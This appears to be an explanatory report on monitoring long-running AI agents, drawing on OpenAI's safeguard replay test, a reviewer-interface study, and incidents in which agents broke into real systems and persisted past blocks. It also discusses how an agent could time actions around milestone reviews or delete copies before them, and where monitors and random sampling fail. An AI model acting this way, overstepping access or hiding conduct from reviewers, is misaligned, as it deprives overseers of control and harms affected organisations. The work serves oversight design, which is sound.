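To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI didn't publish the number of actions in the test or any detection rates, so "considerably more" could mean a rise from 10% to 40% or from 60% to 95%. The replays also didn't reproduce each run exactly, so the model may not have attempted the same thing again. And the set contained only kinds of failure that OpenAI had already discovered.

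The severity grades are hard to interpret too. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine, but it timed out first. OpenAI doesn't explain how it graded severity. If it gave this action a lower grade because no damage occurred, the monitor's results look better because of luck.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. That is encouraging, although an evasion that the monitor missed might have gone unnoticed. The company also said it had made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and was still reducing unnecessary interruptions, but it gave no figures for them.

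### Showing people the consequence

When a monitor pauses a session, a person still has to decide whether it should continue, and to do that they need to see how the steps fit together. Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting an agent's request with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, 20 for each interface. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Some of the unsafe requests were local violations and others were cumulative.

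| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

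The last interface used only facts already in the log. It quoted the user's restriction, listed exactly what the agent was about to send, and connected the two in a sentence above the buttons. In an example about invoices, reviewers read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. They could open the events behind that sentence, but they had to decide for themselves whether the transfer broke the restriction.

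Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts at all. Replacing a short description with the full log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points and more than doubled the time per decision. Reorganising the log cut them by another 8.3 points. Adjusted for differences between people and scenarios, this second reduction was an estimated 7.9 points, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the reorganised log may be no better than the original.

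The consequence view may also make people slightly too cautious. They approved 103 of 120 legitimate requests with it and 105 with the log, but this difference is too small to interpret with any confidence.

The design did not help where it matters most in long tasks. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. No workflow in the study had more than 12 steps, and reviewers who see a violation once a month may tire of looking for one.

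All the consequence statements in the study were correct. In actual use, they would come from the monitor, which missed 11 of 80 cumulative violations. Reviewers with the consequence view approved 22 of the 80 cumulative violations. If they approved everything the monitor missed and the same share of what it found, the monitor and reviewers together would stop about 63% of the violations. Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers could trust a confident but wrong summary too much, and they propose testing this with deliberately faulty summaries.

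### How long two companies took to notice

In two sets of incidents in 2026, developers discovered what their agents had done only by searching through old runs.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner in the exercises, the environment did have access. Over six runs, three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

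The task was to attack a target, so the attacks looked like ordinary progress. They were wrong because of a fact about the environment that neither company knew. Some runs did contain a warning sign, however. In the four runs that affected one organisation, Claude eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop for that reason. In another incident, a newer model reached the same conclusion and ended its attack. Anthropic says real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

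The Australian case began with a request to research public medical spending. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in his *Press conference* (2026) that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent reached public and non-public files, but investigators didn't believe it had seen personal information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Albanese also said the agent had repeatedly run into blocks.

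Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates from documents tabled in parliament. The access occurred on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. The company emailed the agency responsible on 10 September. Its staff found the message a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

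| Unauthorised action | When it happened | How someone first noticed | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of Anthropic's incidents | April | Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs on 23 and 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Claude's upload of a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library | Between April and July | PyPI's security systems removed it automatically | About an hour |
| OpenAI agent's access to the Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI reviewed past runs | Up to 54 days |

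Automatic detection was much faster in the one case where it worked, but 15 real systems had already run the package by then. PyPI's systems also had an easier problem, because a malicious package is harmful no matter who uploads it or why.

The affected organisations were no faster to notice the intrusions. The two that Anthropic reached hadn't detected them. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

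Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI learned of the Medicare access in August, during what MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says* describes as an ongoing review of "misaligned model activity". A review of finished runs can lead to repairs and better safeguards, but it comes too late to count as coverage if the harm is irreversible.

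These cases suggest that a monitor covering the agent's whole trajectory should alert a person when the agent keeps trying after several refusals, even if no single attempt looks serious. They can't show which pattern of oversight works best, because incidents that someone stopped in time rarely make the news.

### Why milestones help, and how they can fail

A milestone review can reveal problems that build up over many steps because the reviewer looks at the work as a whole. Before the billing agent converts the full archive, the engineer can list every file that contains customers' names and every outside party with access to those files. She doesn't need to know which step created the problem. In the same review, she would see the $81,000 in credits as one total.

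But an agent that knows when the review happens could behave differently before and after it. It could also leave a clean result at minute 60 without intending to hide anything. If the agent copies customers' names to an outside service, uses them for a test and deletes the copy before the milestone, the engineer finds nothing in the finished files. OpenAI gives no example of a model that timed its actions around a review, but it warns that a model capable of long tasks can learn an approval system's blind spots.

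The agent's own summary can also miss problems. If the agent hasn't detected that its samples contain real names, the summary won't mention them. If it has lost track of a restriction from three hours ago, the summary may leave that out too. The engineer should therefore work from her original instructions and an independent record of what the agent did. She can use the summary to navigate that record, but not as evidence.

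### Reviewing steps at random

A team can make reviews less predictable by choosing some steps at random and not telling the agent in advance which ones. This is still scheduled review, since no sign of trouble triggers it.

If reviewers examine a share s of all steps and the run contains m bad ones, the chance that they include at least one bad step is:

1 − (1 − s)^m

With a 5% sample, each bad step has a 95% chance of being left out. The chance that all 20 bad steps are left out is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the reviewers see at least one about 64% of the time. If the run contains only one bad step, they see it 5% of the time.

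| Share of steps reviewed | One bad step | Five bad steps | 20 bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% |

Random review is suited to catching repeated misconduct but is nearly useless against a single disastrous command, which needs an approval gate. It may catch even repeated misconduct late. If reviewers check a random 5% of steps, the first bad step they check will be, on average, the agent's twentieth bad step.

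These figures also depend on the reviewer recognising every bad step she sees. If she recognises half of them, the 64% falls to about 40%. When a violation is cumulative, she can learn little from a single sampled step. If she has to compare two particular steps to see the problem, a 5% sample includes both in only one run in 400.

So a random review should show the history behind each sampled step, much as the ledger by Hossain and colleagues does. This takes longer but can be manageable. If the billing agent takes one step every ten seconds, a three-hour job has 1,080 steps, and a 5% sample has 54. Reviewing those takes about 30 minutes at 33 seconds each, the median time with the consequence view. The engineer's three milestone reviews take just as long, so she probably can't do both in full.

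Companies with many runs could instead read a random selection from beginning to end. Reviewers would see each run's whole history, but this works badly when incidents are rare. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006. A random 5% sample, about 7,050 runs, would have had a 26% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have had to read about 55,000 runs. At that scale, software has to screen the runs first and pass suspicious ones to people.

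### A fair comparison

Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by comparing matched pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair would last for hours and end with the same request, but the earlier steps in one would make that request forbidden. They would randomly assign the pairs to single-step approval gates, a trajectory-level monitor, milestone reviews or unannounced sampling, with the same amount of human time for each. Half the milestone reviewers would get the agent's summary, and the other half would get an independent record.

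The researchers would count how many forbidden outcomes each arrangement stopped before any harm occurred, how many legitimate requests it refused, and how many steps passed between the first contributing action and the stop. They would need test cases with both isolated bad steps and long sequences of them, because sampling performs very differently on the two.

Such a study would have to be large. Hossain and colleagues found unsafe approval rates of 24.2% and 32.5%, and reliably distinguishing the two would take about 455 independent decisions on unsafe requests for each interface, nearly four times as many as their study had. OpenAI could answer a narrower question sooner by publishing how many unwanted actions its replay test contained, what share the monitor caught at each level of severity, and how often the monitor paused sessions in which nothing was wrong.
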